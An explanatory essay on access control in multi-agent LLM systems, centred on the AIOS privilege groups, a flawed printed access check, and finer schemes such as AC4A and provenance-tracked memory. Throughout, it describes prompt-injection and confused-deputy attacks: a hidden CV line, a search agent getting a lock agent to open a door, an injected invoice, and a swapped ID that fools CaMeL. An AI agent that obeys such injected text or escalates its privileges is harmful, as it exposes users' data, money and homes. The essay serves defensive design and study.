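# Privilege groups and audit logs as safeguards in multi-agent LLM systems that share resources

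## Shared resources, access control and the two attacks

Privilege groups and audit logs are two safeguards for computer systems that run several AI agents side by side. A privilege group is a list of the agents allowed to use a given agent's resources; the system refuses all others. An audit log records every access request, decision, action and permission change, and is kept out of the agents' reach. Operating systems have had both for decades. In *AIOS*, Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied privilege groups to software built on language models by designing an operating system that assigns them to agents.

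An agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, calls tools and keeps a memory. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as running in a loop. At each step the model receives the user's prompt, the actions so far with their results, and the contents of the memory. It then produces the next action, and the result is added to the input for the next step. The model only emits text. Other code treats that text as a request and executes it, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file. A natural safeguard is therefore an access check, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each request before it is executed.

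### What the agents share

The motivating example in *AIOS* is a travel agent that books flights, reserves hotels, processes payments and updates a calendar. Suppose four agents on one system divide such work. The travel agent plans the trip and hands out tasks. The payments agent holds the user's card credential and the tool that charges the card. The search agent reads web pages, and the mail agent reads the user's mailbox and sends email from it.

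These four agents share resources as well as a user. Each has an interaction history, the stored record of its exchanges with the model, its tools, its users and the other agents. The travel agent's history probably contains a passport number. Files and a vector database (a store that retrieves passages by similarity of meaning) hold whatever must outlast a session. In AIOS, once an agent's history fills 80 per cent of its block of working memory, the system moves the less used items to disk. One history can therefore be split between memory and disk, and an access rule that covers only memory leaves the items on disk unprotected.

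Agents also share tools, the passwords and keys those tools need, and the channels on which they send each other messages. Some systems broadcast every message to all agents, and others deliver it to one. The model is a shared resource too. Mei and colleagues tested up to 250 agents at a time, which by default queued for a single model that could handle one prompt at once. An agent that floods such a model with requests keeps the others from using it.

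Isolating the agents completely would remove most of the danger, but also much of the benefit of having them work together. The payments agent, for example, cannot pay for a hotel without knowing which hotel. *AIM* (2026), a proposal for memory that several agents and users share, cites an earlier system in which a common pool of memories improved the agents' answers to questions, and another that gives agents both a private and a shared store. The system needs a way to share some things with some agents.

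### The access matrix

Access control is the part of a system that decides which programs may do what to which things. The standard picture of it is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put the parties that act in the rows (he called them domains; the usual word now is subjects) and the things that need protection, the objects, in the columns. Each cell holds the rights of one subject over one object. For the four agents, part of such an access matrix might look like this:

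| | Travel agent's history | Payments agent's history | Mailbox | Card-charging tool | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | read, write | – | – | – | – |
| Payments agent | read | read, write | – | call | – |
| Search agent | – | – | – | – | call |
| Mail agent | read | – | read, send | – | – |

The payments agent reads the travel agent's history for the booking details, and the mail agent reads it to send the itinerary. Only the payments agent can charge the card. In Lampson's access matrix, subjects are also objects, so the right to send a message to the payments agent would be an entry in a column for that agent. This example assumes that all four agents can message each other.

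Access control works only if the system knows who is making each request. In Lampson's design, the system, not the sender, attaches the sender's identity to each message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and process 6389 cannot change the first number. The sender does write the rest of the message, so opening it with "this is the travel agent" does not prove who sent it.

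Most cells of a real access matrix are empty, so designers rarely store the whole grid. They can store it by column, giving each object an access control list of the subjects that may use it, or by row, giving each subject a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. The paper compares an access control list to a shop clerk's list of credit customers, and a capability to a door key.

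Access lists and tickets hold the same information. A list-based guard has to search its list at every request, but it identifies the requester. Checking a ticket is quicker, but the ticket works for anyone who holds it, however they got it, which makes it harder to establish afterwards who was accountable. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that most real systems combine the two, with a list-based guard that issues temporary tickets.

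A privilege group is a coarse access list, because a single list covers all of an agent's resources. For the travel agent in the table, the group would contain the travel agent itself, the payments agent and the mail agent. An access list works well with an audit log because the access check already has the requester's identity to log.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight principles for designing such mechanisms. Two of them appear in nearly all later research on agents.

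Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to investigate if someone misuses a right. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object, by every route, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since.

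Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because it assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a user states a goal and the agent then picks the steps, often after it has seen intermediate results. For example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service, which discloses the data to an outsider. The smallest sufficient set of rights therefore depends on a plan that does not exist yet when the user grants them. According to *AC4A* (2026), which proposes finer permissions for agents, current systems give an agent either everything a service offers or no access at all.

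Complete mediation is hard to achieve because one action by an agent can trigger several others. An agent that isn't allowed to use a file-deletion tool may still be allowed to run scripts, which can delete files. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions runtime controls actually check, cites a finding from ActPlane that checks on tool calls alone miss actions that reach the system indirectly. ActPlane is a system that enforces agent policies in the operating system's kernel.

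### Two meanings of privilege escalation

Privilege escalation ordinarily means obtaining or using rights beyond one's own. Y-Security's *Testing for Privilege Escalation* (2024) gives the usual division. Escalation is vertical when someone reaches the resources of a more privileged account, such as an administrator's, and horizontal when they reach those of a similar account, as when one online bank customer sees another's details. The search agent would escalate horizontally by reading the mailbox and vertically by gaining the power to edit privilege groups.

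Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "privilege escalation" much more broadly in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a user's query q, let T(q) be the minimal set of actions that fulfils it. An agent commits privilege escalation if it produces any action τ outside T(q) while the system works on q. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, and their arguments count, so calling the right tool with the wrong account number is an escalation.

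Each definition counts some actions as escalation that the other does not. Suppose the user has asked only for a summary of new mail. An email from a stranger contains a request to pay an invoice, the mail agent passes the request on, and the payments agent pays. Neither agent exceeded its rights under the matrix, since the mail agent may send messages and the payments agent may call the card-charging tool. Both the message and the payment are escalations under Ji and colleagues' definition, because a summary needs neither. Now suppose the user asks what the hotel cost, and the only record of the price is in the payments agent's history. The travel agent reads it through a copy on disk that no check covers. This is clearly horizontal escalation in the ordinary sense, but it isn't escalation under Ji and colleagues' wider definition, because the task needed that action.

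The ordinary definition of escalation compares an action with a grant, while the wide one compares it with a purpose. An access check can enforce the ordinary definition by looking up a cell, but it cannot look up T(q). Ji and colleagues describe that set as oracle-defined and concede that a defender often does not know it in advance. A defence that scores well against one kind of escalation may therefore do little against the other, so readers of the 2026 literature have to check which kind a figure refers to.

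### The confused deputy

The invoice is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a component with legitimate rights to use them for a party that lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler was in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory, so that it could collect statistics in (SYSX)STAT on how customers used the programming language. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing records were in the same directory, as (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license,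 and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked the request and applied its rule correctly. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the user who had invoked it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when someone else gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated reason.

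The obvious fixes worked poorly. A compiler that refused all names in SYSX would also refuse people with a legitimate reason to use files there. The staff added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy concluded in favour of capabilities. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no such capability to pass. Hardy left it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem, and privilege groups are access lists.

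Ji and colleagues staged the same attack among agents. A search agent with no right to control a household's front door broadcast a request to unlock it, and a smart-lock agent that had the right unlocked it. They also describe a related attack from Android phones, called collusion, in which two apps combine rights that are harmless separately. One app reads the mail credentials, and the other sends them out over its internet connection. The mail agent and the search agent could combine their rights in the same way.

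### Why language models make both attacks easier

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The four agents could pick up such a line from a web page, an email, a stored history or a message from one another.

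Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send commands and data to the database separately so that it never executes what a visitor typed into a form. A language model instead receives the user's request, the web page and the other agent's message as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

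This makes both attacks easier. Escalation on a conventional system usually takes a bug in a program or in the kernel, and Hardy's user needed a particular compiler with a particular license. Against an agent, a persuasive sentence can be enough if the attacker writes it somewhere the agent will read it. Hardy's remedy also looks weaker here, at least if the only evidence for it is the compiler's tidy structure. The compiler writes statistics at one point in its code and debugging output at another, so a programmer can attach the right ticket to each, but a model that holds two tickets chooses between them under the influence of text that the attacker may have written.

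Models vary widely in how often they attempt a forbidden action when injected text prompts them to. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with injected text that presented such an action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind that companies deploy in volume, attempted the action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19 per cent. One flagship model never attempted it. The test counted attempts inside a sandbox, and whether an attempt succeeds depends on the code around the model.

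Users often want their agents to follow instructions from outside sources, so ignoring all such instructions would not be a solution. Siu and colleagues give the example of "Bake at 350°F" in a recipe on a website. Nobody has authenticated the source, but an agent that is supposed to follow the recipe should obey the instruction. They therefore count an instruction from an unauthenticated source as an attack only if the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. A table of rights cannot determine whether an action serves that purpose.

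Outside text can also do harm without changing the plan. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and a second model, which has no part in the planning, processes the untrusted text. A homeowner asked the system to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added a line to that message with a different ID. CaMeL followed the homeowner's two steps in the right order, reading the message and then granting access, but it gave the access to the attacker.

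## The AIOS design: one privilege group for each agent

AIOS, which Mei and colleagues built at Rutgers University, manages agents roughly the way an ordinary operating system manages programs. An agent queries the model or opens a file by sending a system call, a request in a fixed format, to a kernel that holds the resources and executes the requests. This kernel runs on top of the computer's ordinary kernel and has separate modules for the model, scheduling, memory, storage and tools. Another module, the access manager, protects each agent's data from the other agents.

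Suppose the mail agent tries to read the itinerary in the travel agent's history. Its code calls a function in a library that comes with AIOS, which sends the request over HTTP to the kernel, on the same machine or a different one. The kernel gives the request its own thread, and the module that manages that resource executes the request when its turn comes. The access manager is supposed to check the mail agent's permissions before the module executes the request.

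The check is ordinary code outside the model, so injected text can change what an agent requests without changing the rule that decides whether the request is allowed. But the check covers only requests that reach the AIOS kernel. Mei and colleagues' diagram of the system omits, "for simplicity", the queries that agents send directly to the computer's operating system. An agent that opens a file this way bypasses the privilege groups. If all the agents run under one user account, ordinary file permissions don't separate them either.

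### Two versions of the access manager

In the March 2024 version of the AIOS paper, each agent has its own privilege group, and the access manager denies agents outside that group access to the agent's resources, such as its interaction history. The access manager also keeps audit logs, which Mei and colleagues present as a protection against "privilege attacks".

The AIOS paper cites two older works on such attacks. Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explained how a doctored compiler can put a back door into a login program without leaving a trace in the source code. Bugiel and colleagues (2012) studied confused-deputy and collusion attacks between Android apps. Privilege groups would stop neither attack. Thompson's attacker controls the software that performs the check, and possibly the software that writes the log. In the Android attacks, each app stays within its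 own permissions, so each request passes when the system checks it separately. A log could at least show afterwards which requests had followed one another, which made logging important in the original design.

The August 2025 version's description of the access manager does not include an audit log. The access manager does protect "tool usage logs", which record the tools an agent has used and are treated as the agent's private data, like its history. An audit log would record the access manager's own decisions. If the search agent requested the payments agent's history and the access manager refused, the tool usage logs would not necessarily show it.

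The later version adds a hashmap to store the permissions, a table in which the system finds an entry directly from its key, here an agent's identifier. It also adds a prompt for users to confirm irreversible operations, such as deletion, overwriting and privilege changes.

The later wording is also less clear about what a group is. The access manager assigns each agent to "a specific privilege group", which suggests that each agent belongs to one group whose members all share with each other. But the next sentence requires the requester to be in the other agent's group, which fits a separate list for each owner, as does the 2024 version. Separate lists let permission run in one direction only. With shared groups, if the payments agent and the mail agent could both read the travel agent's history, all three would be in one group, and the mail agent could also read the payments agent's history.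 Separate lists can allow or refuse each of the 12 ordered pairs of requester and owner among four agents independently, which gives 4,096 possible arrangements, while there are only 15 ways to divide four agents into shared groups.

### The three functions and a worked example

Appendix A.8 of the paper lists the access manager's functions. In the August 2025 version it gives only their names, their arguments and a comment on each, with placeholders where the code would go:

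- `add_privilege(sid, tid)` puts one agent into another agent's privilege group.
- `check_access(sid, tid)` tests whether the source agent, which makes the request, is in the group of the target agent, whose data it wants.
- `ask_permission(operation)` asks the user to confirm an irreversible operation before the agent executes it.

Number the four agents from the travel example: 1 for travel, 2 for payments, 3 for search and 4 for mail. As before, the payments agent and the mail agent need the travel agent's history. Suppose the user now also wants prices in the itinerary, so the travel agent needs the payments agent's history. Suppose too that the developer of the search agent has put it in its own group, thinking that an agent needs this to read its own data. The setup takes four calls:

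```
add_privilege(2, 1)    # payments into travel's group
add_privilege(4, 1)    # mail into travel's group
add_privilege(1, 2)    # travel into payments' group
add_privilege(3, 3)    # search into its own group
```

The hashmap then has three entries. The travel agent's group is {2, 4}, the payments agent's is {1} and the search agent's is {3}. The mail agent has no entry because nobody has joined its group. If `check_access` works as the comment describes, and a missing entry counts as an empty group, the result is this matrix:

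| Requester | Travel agent's resources | Payments agent's resources | Search agent's resources | Mail agent's resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | own | allowed | refused | refused |
| Payments agent | allowed | own | refused | refused |
| Search agent | refused | refused | own | refused |
| Mail agent | allowed | refused | refused | own |

The cells marked "own" reflect the assumption that an agent can always use its own data. The description of the access manager covers only requests for other agents' data, so the search agent's extra entry should make no difference.

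Each column here stands for an agent, whereas a column in Lampson's matrix can stand for a single file or tool. The travel agent needed only the hotel price, but it had to join a group that also gives it access to the payments agent's tool usage log and whatever else AIOS counts as that agent's resources. The developer cannot grant access to the price alone, because `check_access` has no argument for the item requested.

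A tool that belongs to no agent has no column. Another AIOS module, the tool manager, validates the parameters of tool calls so that a malformed call doesn't crash the tool, and makes a call wait if too many agents are already using the tool. Neither step checks whether the calling agent is allowed to use the tool, so the privilege groups would protect the card-charging tool only if AIOS treated it as belonging to the payments agent.

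### A lookup error in the printed code

An intermediate revision of the paper printed working code for these functions, and `check_access` looks up the wrong entry. It should take the target's group and test whether the requester is in it. Instead it takes the requester's own group and tests whether the requester is in that. In simplified notation, the printed line and its correction are:

```
return sid in groups[sid]    # as printed
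return sid in groups[tid]    # corrected
```

The target plays no part in the printed test, so a requester gets the same answer whichever agent's data it wants. For the four agents the results are:

| Request | Intended answer | Result of the printed line |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent asks for the travel agent's history | allowed | error, because the mail agent has no entry |
| Payments agent asks for the travel agent's history | allowed | refused, because its own group is {1} |
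| Travel agent asks for the payments agent's history | allowed | refused, because its own group is {2, 4} |
| Search agent asks for the travel agent's history | refused | allowed, because its own group is {3} |
| Search agent asks for the payments agent's history | refused | allowed, for the same reason |

A developer would soon notice the first three failures, since the agents could not do their work. The last two are more dangerous because nothing stops working. A harmless-looking entry now lets the search agent, which reads web pages that anyone may have written, read the passport number in the travel agent's history and the payments agent's entire history. If the developers had put all four agents in their own groups, the printed line would have allowed every request on the system.

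The correction changes one identifier, but the line still raises an error if the target has no entry, as when any agent asks for the mail agent's data. The function should treat a missing entry as an empty group and refuse the request.

The AIOS software may not have the error in the printed code. The appendix of that revision has other mistakes that running software could not have had. For example, its function for restoring interrupted model output takes a lock and then calls a second function that waits for the same lock, so it would hang forever. Mei and colleagues interrupted and restored model output in their experiments, and the final text was identical, so the software they ran must have differed from the printed code at that point. No experiment tested the access manager, so there is no comparable evidence for it. The August 2025 version of the appendix removes the code, including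 the faulty line, and its comment describes the correct rule. Anyone who built on the earlier listing can test their code with the five requests in the table.

### Missing functions and unguarded routes

Even with the line corrected, the three functions are not enough to run a system. `add_privilege` adds an agent to a group, but no function removes it. The mail agent can therefore still read the travel agent's history after the trip is over. If an administrator deletes the mail agent and the system later gives its number to a new agent, the new agent inherits the permission.

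The functions don't distinguish reading from writing either, although the accompanying text describes control over both. `check_access` takes two agents and returns one answer. The payments agent only needs to read the travel agent's history, but the same permission would let it write there. User confirmation would catch some of the damage, since overwriting and deletion are listed as operations that need it, but adding a new item is not among the examples. An attacker who controls the payments agent could therefore add an instruction to the travel agent's history, and the travel agent might later read and follow it.

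The listing does not restrict who may call `add_privilege`. If agents can call it, the search agent can add itself to the payments agent's group, and every later check, working as designed, will allow its requests. The intermediate revision's table of system calls lists `check_access` and `ask_permission` under the access manager but omits `add_privilege`, so perhaps only kernel code was meant to call it. According to the text, the user also confirms privilege changes. That would help if the kernel always asked and the user read the prompt before approving it, but the listing does not connect `add_privilege` to `ask_permission`. In the intermediate revision's table, `ask_permission` takes an agent identifier and the operation. The August 2025 listing drops the identifier, so the user may not learn which agent requested the change unless the operation's description includes it.

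The check also depends on `sid` identifying the real requester. Lampson's system ensured this by attaching the sender's identity itself. In AIOS's printed code, the object that represents a system call takes an agent's name and the request data when the kernel creates it, but the code does not show how the kernel verifies the name. This matters more when requests reach the kernel over a network from another machine.

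It is also unclear where the check happens. The scheduler, which passes requests to the modules, receives the model and the memory, storage and tool managers when it starts, but not the access manager. The memory manager's function for fetching an item takes the item's identifier but not an agent's. The check would therefore have to happen before a request reaches the scheduler, or in code that the appendix leaves out. A developer who adds a new way to read memory also has to remember to add the check.

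An agent that may read a file can expose it to agents that may not by creating a publicly accessible link. AIOS storage supports such links, and the library offers the function to agents as `share_file`. Suppose the payments agent may read one of the travel agent's files and creates a link to it. The search agent is not in the travel agent's group, but it can open the link like anyone else, and the access manager never receives a request from one agent for another's data. To prevent this, AIOS would have to treat creating a link as a permission change.

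Damage to files is easier to repair than disclosure. The storage manager keeps up to 20 earlier versions of a file by default and can restore one by its position in the sequence or by its time. According to Mei and colleagues' README, the rollback feature in AIOS's terminal works only when a separate database server is running. Restoring a file doesn't help if an agent has already read a passport number and sent it elsewhere.

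### The state of the software

The project's documentation describes the access manager as "still under development". AIOS's *Access* repeats the paper's account of the hashmap, then describes two kinds of access control list for each agent, both marked "TBD". The system would create a static list when someone installs the agent, and only the agent's developer could change it. It would create a dynamic list when the agent starts and update it as other agents come and go.

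The two lists would fill some of the gaps in the printed functions. Updating a list when an agent disappears would remove the mail agent's leftover permission, and reserving the static list for the developer would at least identify someone who may change it. But the developer of the travel agent probably doesn't know which other agents a user will install, and the user, whose passport number is at risk, has no stated part in drawing up either list. The documentation also doesn't specify which list takes precedence when they disagree, for example when the static list refuses the mail agent and the dynamic list allows it.

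The project's READMEs contain little about access control. In one from December 2024, Mei and colleagues list the problems AIOS addresses, naming scheduling, context switching and the management of memory, storage and tools. They don't name access control, but the list ends in "etc.", so the omission proves little. A later README, in a copy from April 2026, describes an experimental rewrite in the programming language Rust with basic versions of six modules, which do not include the access manager. Mei and colleagues warn there that the rewrite does not yet match the main software. The same file lists account registration, user verification and a data privacy mechanism among techniques for a mode of AIOS that is still in progress, while the mode in which agents use a kernel on another machine already works.

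### What the experiments measured

Mei and colleagues tested whether agents do their tasks as well on AIOS as without it, how much faster the system runs, and how it copes with more agents. To compare task performance, they ran agents from five existing frameworks on four sets of tasks, three in programming and one for general assistants. Scores stayed the same or rose slightly with AIOS. ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 48.8 per cent without AIOS.

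The gains in speed were larger. AIOS completed up to 2.1 times as many system calls per second, and in one comparison of scheduling methods it roughly halved the total running time. When the researchers raised the number of agents from 250 to 2,000, running time grew roughly in proportion. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so they copied problems to give every agent a task.

None of these experiments tests access control. An agent solving a programming problem doesn't need another agent's history, and the scores measure only whether it solved the problem. The agents would have scored just as well with an access manager that allowed every request. The results also don't show how long the access check takes, though one hashmap lookup should take very little time compared with a call to a language model. The paper lists protection against "unauthorized access of other agents' memory" as a direction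 for future research. Ji and colleagues, who were outside the project, came closest to a security test when they staged their smart-lock attack on AIOS.

In a simple direct test, the tester would list which agents should be able to read and write which data, send every possible request, and count how many were wrongly allowed and how many wrongly refused. With one kind of access, this takes 12 requests for four agents, 62,250 for the 250 agents in the speed experiments, and nearly four million for 2,000 agents. A computer can send that many requests, but someone must first decide whether each should be allowed, and AIOS has no method for doing so.

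That decision would become more complicated if agents shared a communal pool of memory and storage, which Mei and colleagues also suggest as future work so that one agent can benefit from what another has learned. Privilege groups assume that every item has one owner, whose group determines who may read it. If the travel agent and the payments agent both contribute to a note about a hotel booking, the note has no single owner, and one agent's group may allow the mail agent to read it while the other's does not.

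## Deciding which agents may read what

An access check can only enforce groups that somebody has chosen, and in AIOS the developer makes that choice. A sensible procedure is for the administrator to first list every history, file, store, tool and message channel, along with any copies, such as the part of a history that AIOS has moved to disk. The administrator then records, for each task, what each agent must read and write. The groups are defined last, because a group defined before these needs are known is likely to allow reads that no task requires.

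The list may show that an agent needs a single fact rather than access to a whole history. The travel agent, for example, needs only the hotel price from the payments agent. The payments agent could send the price in a message or write it to a booking record that holds nothing else.

### Lists, roles, customers and labels

A separate list for each agent, as in AIOS, can most closely match what each agent needs to read, but it also takes the most work. Twelve agents make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of reader and owner, and a thirteenth agent would add another 24.

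Grouping agents by role takes one decision per agent. A new billing agent, for example, joins the billing group and gets its rights. But every member also gets access to whatever any other member needs. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), existing frameworks either share all memory or isolate each agent's store completely. The survey suggests roles as a compromise, so that a project-manager agent could read a developer agent's summaries without seeing the code changes. This would also require storing the summaries separately from the changes.

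Roles can also separate reading from editing. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), owners control a shared workspace, stewards can edit its contents, and viewers can load and query it but not change the original. The workspace never stores conversations, reasoning traces or tool logs. This may protect users as much as the roles do, because a transcript that isn't stored can't expose private details such as a passport number.

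If the agents serve several customers, the boundary between customers usually matters more than the one between roles. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments in which agents searched one pool of memories and retrieved other users' entries. Splitting the pool by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking each result's owner was enough to prevent this kind of leak. Grouping agents by customer does not separate one customer's agents from each other, so a system may need both kinds of boundary. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) nest the two, so a record can be visible to one agent, a team of agents or a whole customer account.

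Attribute labels allow finer rules, such as letting billing agents read the invoices of only the customer they are serving. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) added a very simple version to AIOS. Each memory has an owner and a label, "private" or "shared". The kernel returns a memory only if the requester owns it or the label is "shared", and it treats a missing or malformed label as private. In 450 trials with everything private, no agent received another's memory. In 450 more with sharing switched on, agents retrieved 1,798 items, none from the conversations that stay private by default.

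Those trials cover only the two extremes. An item labeled "shared" is readable by every agent, so a developer can't use the label to share it with the mail agent alone. The rule also depends on whether the kernel can identify the user a request concerns. During development, Lum and Zhang found that substituting the agent's identifier for the user's mixed up different users' data. Their system still uses the agent's identifier when it has no better one.

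The same experiments suggest that complete isolation would make an assistant worse at using the user's profile. With GPT-4o, an assistant that received the other agents' memories scored 4.69 out of 5 on this measure, while one with a memory service set to private only scored 1.05. Lum and Zhang credit the kernel's management of memory for the gap. But the private-only assistant had no access to what the other agents had learned, so much of the gap probably comes from sharing itself.

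### Twelve agents, and data that travels

An attacker who takes over one of 12 agents can read the other 11 agents' histories if all 12 are in one group. With three groups of four, the attacker can read three, and the check allows 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 of the 132 ordered pairs of agents. If the administrator then adds one agent to a second group of four, that agent can read seven histories, three from its old group and four from its new one.

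The check limits who can open a history, but not where the contents go afterwards. If agent B may read A's history and agent C may read B's, C can learn A's data from whatever B has copied into its own history. The histories an agent might learn from therefore include those it can read, those that their owners can read, and so on until there are no new histories to add.

With the AIOS groups set up earlier for the four travel agents, the check allowed three of the 12 pairs. Data can travel between four pairs, because the mail agent can learn from the travel agent's history what the travel agent read in the payments agent's history, even though the check would refuse a direct request from the mail agent for that history.

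The effect grows quickly when agents belong to more than one group:

| Arrangement of 12 agents | Pairs the check allows | Most histories one agent can read, besides its own | Pairs between which data can travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 12 | 132 | 11 | 132 |
| Three groups of four | 36 | 3 | 36 |
| One agent from the first group also joins the second | 44 | 7 | 68 |
| One agent from the second group also joins the third | 52 | 8 | 132 |

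In the last row, the check blocks 80 of the 132 pairs, yet data from any agent could eventually reach any other. This is an upper limit, since an agent may never read a given item or keep a copy. But the calculation leaves out messages, which can carry data between agents that share no group. The administrator should therefore review agents that belong to several groups most closely.

### AC4A and permissions on parts of a resource

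Finer permissions reduce what an agent can read. *AC4A*, by Sharma and Grossman, lets a user grant an agent access to part of a resource, such as one month of a calendar. Sharma and Grossman assume that the agent may be mistaken or malicious, but they trust the framework, the permissions it receives, and the applications that describe their own resources.

Each application arranges its resources in a resource type tree. A calendar's tree might run from Year to Month to Day, so that `Year(2026)::Month(June)` stands for all events in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, as in `Year(?)::Month(January)`. The application also defines its actions, typically read, write and create. A permission pairs one action with one set of resources and covers everything below them in the tree. If the developer later adds working hours beneath Day, existing permissions for a day will also cover its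 working hours, which the user never considered when granting those permissions.

When an agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and runs the application's permission function on the name of the operation and its actual arguments. The function returns the permissions that the call needs. Suppose the travel agent may read June and asks for events from 20 June to 10 July. A function that works in whole months would return:

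```
needed:     read June 2026, read July 2026
granted:    read June 2026
remaining:  read July 2026
```

AC4A finds the last line with `resource_difference(Need, Have)`, another function that the application supplies, which returns the part of the need that a granted permission doesn't cover. The framework applies it to each granted permission in turn, separately for each action. It allows the call only if no part of the need remains uncovered, so here it refuses the call. The user's dashboard shows what was missing.

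Sharma and Grossman state that the check is sound as long as `resource_difference` never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned an empty set would satisfy it, and AC4A would then allow any call for which the agent held at least one permission with the right action. A sound function must return at least every part of the need that the granted permission doesn't cover.

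The permission function can also be wrong. If it reports that an operation reads January when the operation reads to the middle of February, AC4A allows the extra two weeks. For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts the agent may not see. Parts that match no entry stay visible, so a redesign could expose data. Sharma and Grossman consider the upkeep of these descriptions the main practical limitation of their system.

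Users can write permissions by hand or have a language model draft them from a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July". The model can also infer them from the user's request or the agent's plan. After a refusal, the agent can ask the user for permission, look for a workaround, or have the model draft the missing permission for the user to approve. Prompt injection could manipulate the model that drafts permissions. In a mode called YOLO, the system grants the drafted permission without asking the user, and Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as not secure at all beyond its logging.

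The AC4A paper evaluates its system with two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July or create an event in June. It could search for flights, but it could not book one or read the credit card until the user granted those permissions. The researchers deliberately triggered forbidden requests, and AC4A blocked them. The case studies show that the mechanism works on realistic applications, but they give no attack success rate and no count of legitimate requests refused. The prototype also applies the same set of permissions to its API-based and browser-based agents, so separating four agents would require a separate set for each.

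### Permissions that follow the data

Once an agent has read the June calendar, AC4A doesn't control what that agent tells others. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by permanently recording which agents contributed to each shared memory fragment and which resources they used. It also keeps two sets of permissions, one for which users may invoke which agents and one for which agents may use which resources.

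Let A(m) and R(m) be the agents and resources behind fragment m. Let A(u,t) be the agents that user u may invoke at time t, and R(a,t) the resources that agent a may then use. When a serves u, it may read m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u,t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a,t).

Suppose the payments agent writes a note using the booking record and the card statement. The mail agent may use the booking record but not the statement, so the system doesn't let it read the note, even if the note is in shared memory. The system checks current permissions, so an agent that loses access to the statement also loses access to older notes based on it.

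Rezazadeh and colleagues tested shared memory with five users and six agents, each of which could search news articles on one subject. When half of the users' questions overlapped, sharing reduced calls to the article collections by up to 61 per cent compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. Every user had full access, so this experiment did not test the restrictions. In another, the researchers granted and withdrew permissions as five users asked 100 scientific questions. Users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time, but no test included an attacker.

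The rule works only if the record of sources is complete. An agent might write a new note from an old fragment without opening the original statement. Unless the system copies the fragment's sources to the new note, the new note loses the restriction. *MAP-Graph* (2026) proposes that each memory keep references to the memories it came from, because a memory's text alone doesn't show whether an earlier source was private or has since been revoked.

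*Entity-Collision* (2026) documents a real case of a lost label. A memory system extracted facts from an agent's private records and stored them with an empty owner field, which the system treated as shared. In the paper's example, Alice's note about a 3 pm meeting became a fact that other agents could read. The developers fixed the error before outside users had access by adding one line of code that copied the owner from the original record. Systems that track information flow similarly carry labels over from the source for all the data an agent handles.

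### Leaks through searches and messages

Margalit and colleagues tested their own memory service, MemClaw, with four teams of six agents in one customer account. One agent in each team stored a secret for its team and another for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. In 164 of the 192 searches, the agent was not entitled to see the secret, but the service returned it in 72 of them. The service also failed to return the secret in four of the 28 searches where the agent was entitled to see it.

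These searches used a key valid for the whole account and filtered by the searcher's team, so they tested the filter rather than the agents' own credentials. A separate test on other records found no leaks in 80 searches across teams. But when the researchers gave an agent its own restricted key, it could fetch another team's record by its identifier, because the code checked only the customer account. After a fix the next day, all 36 attempts to do this failed. *AIM* enforces access in the search index, so a search can retrieve private memories only for their owner.

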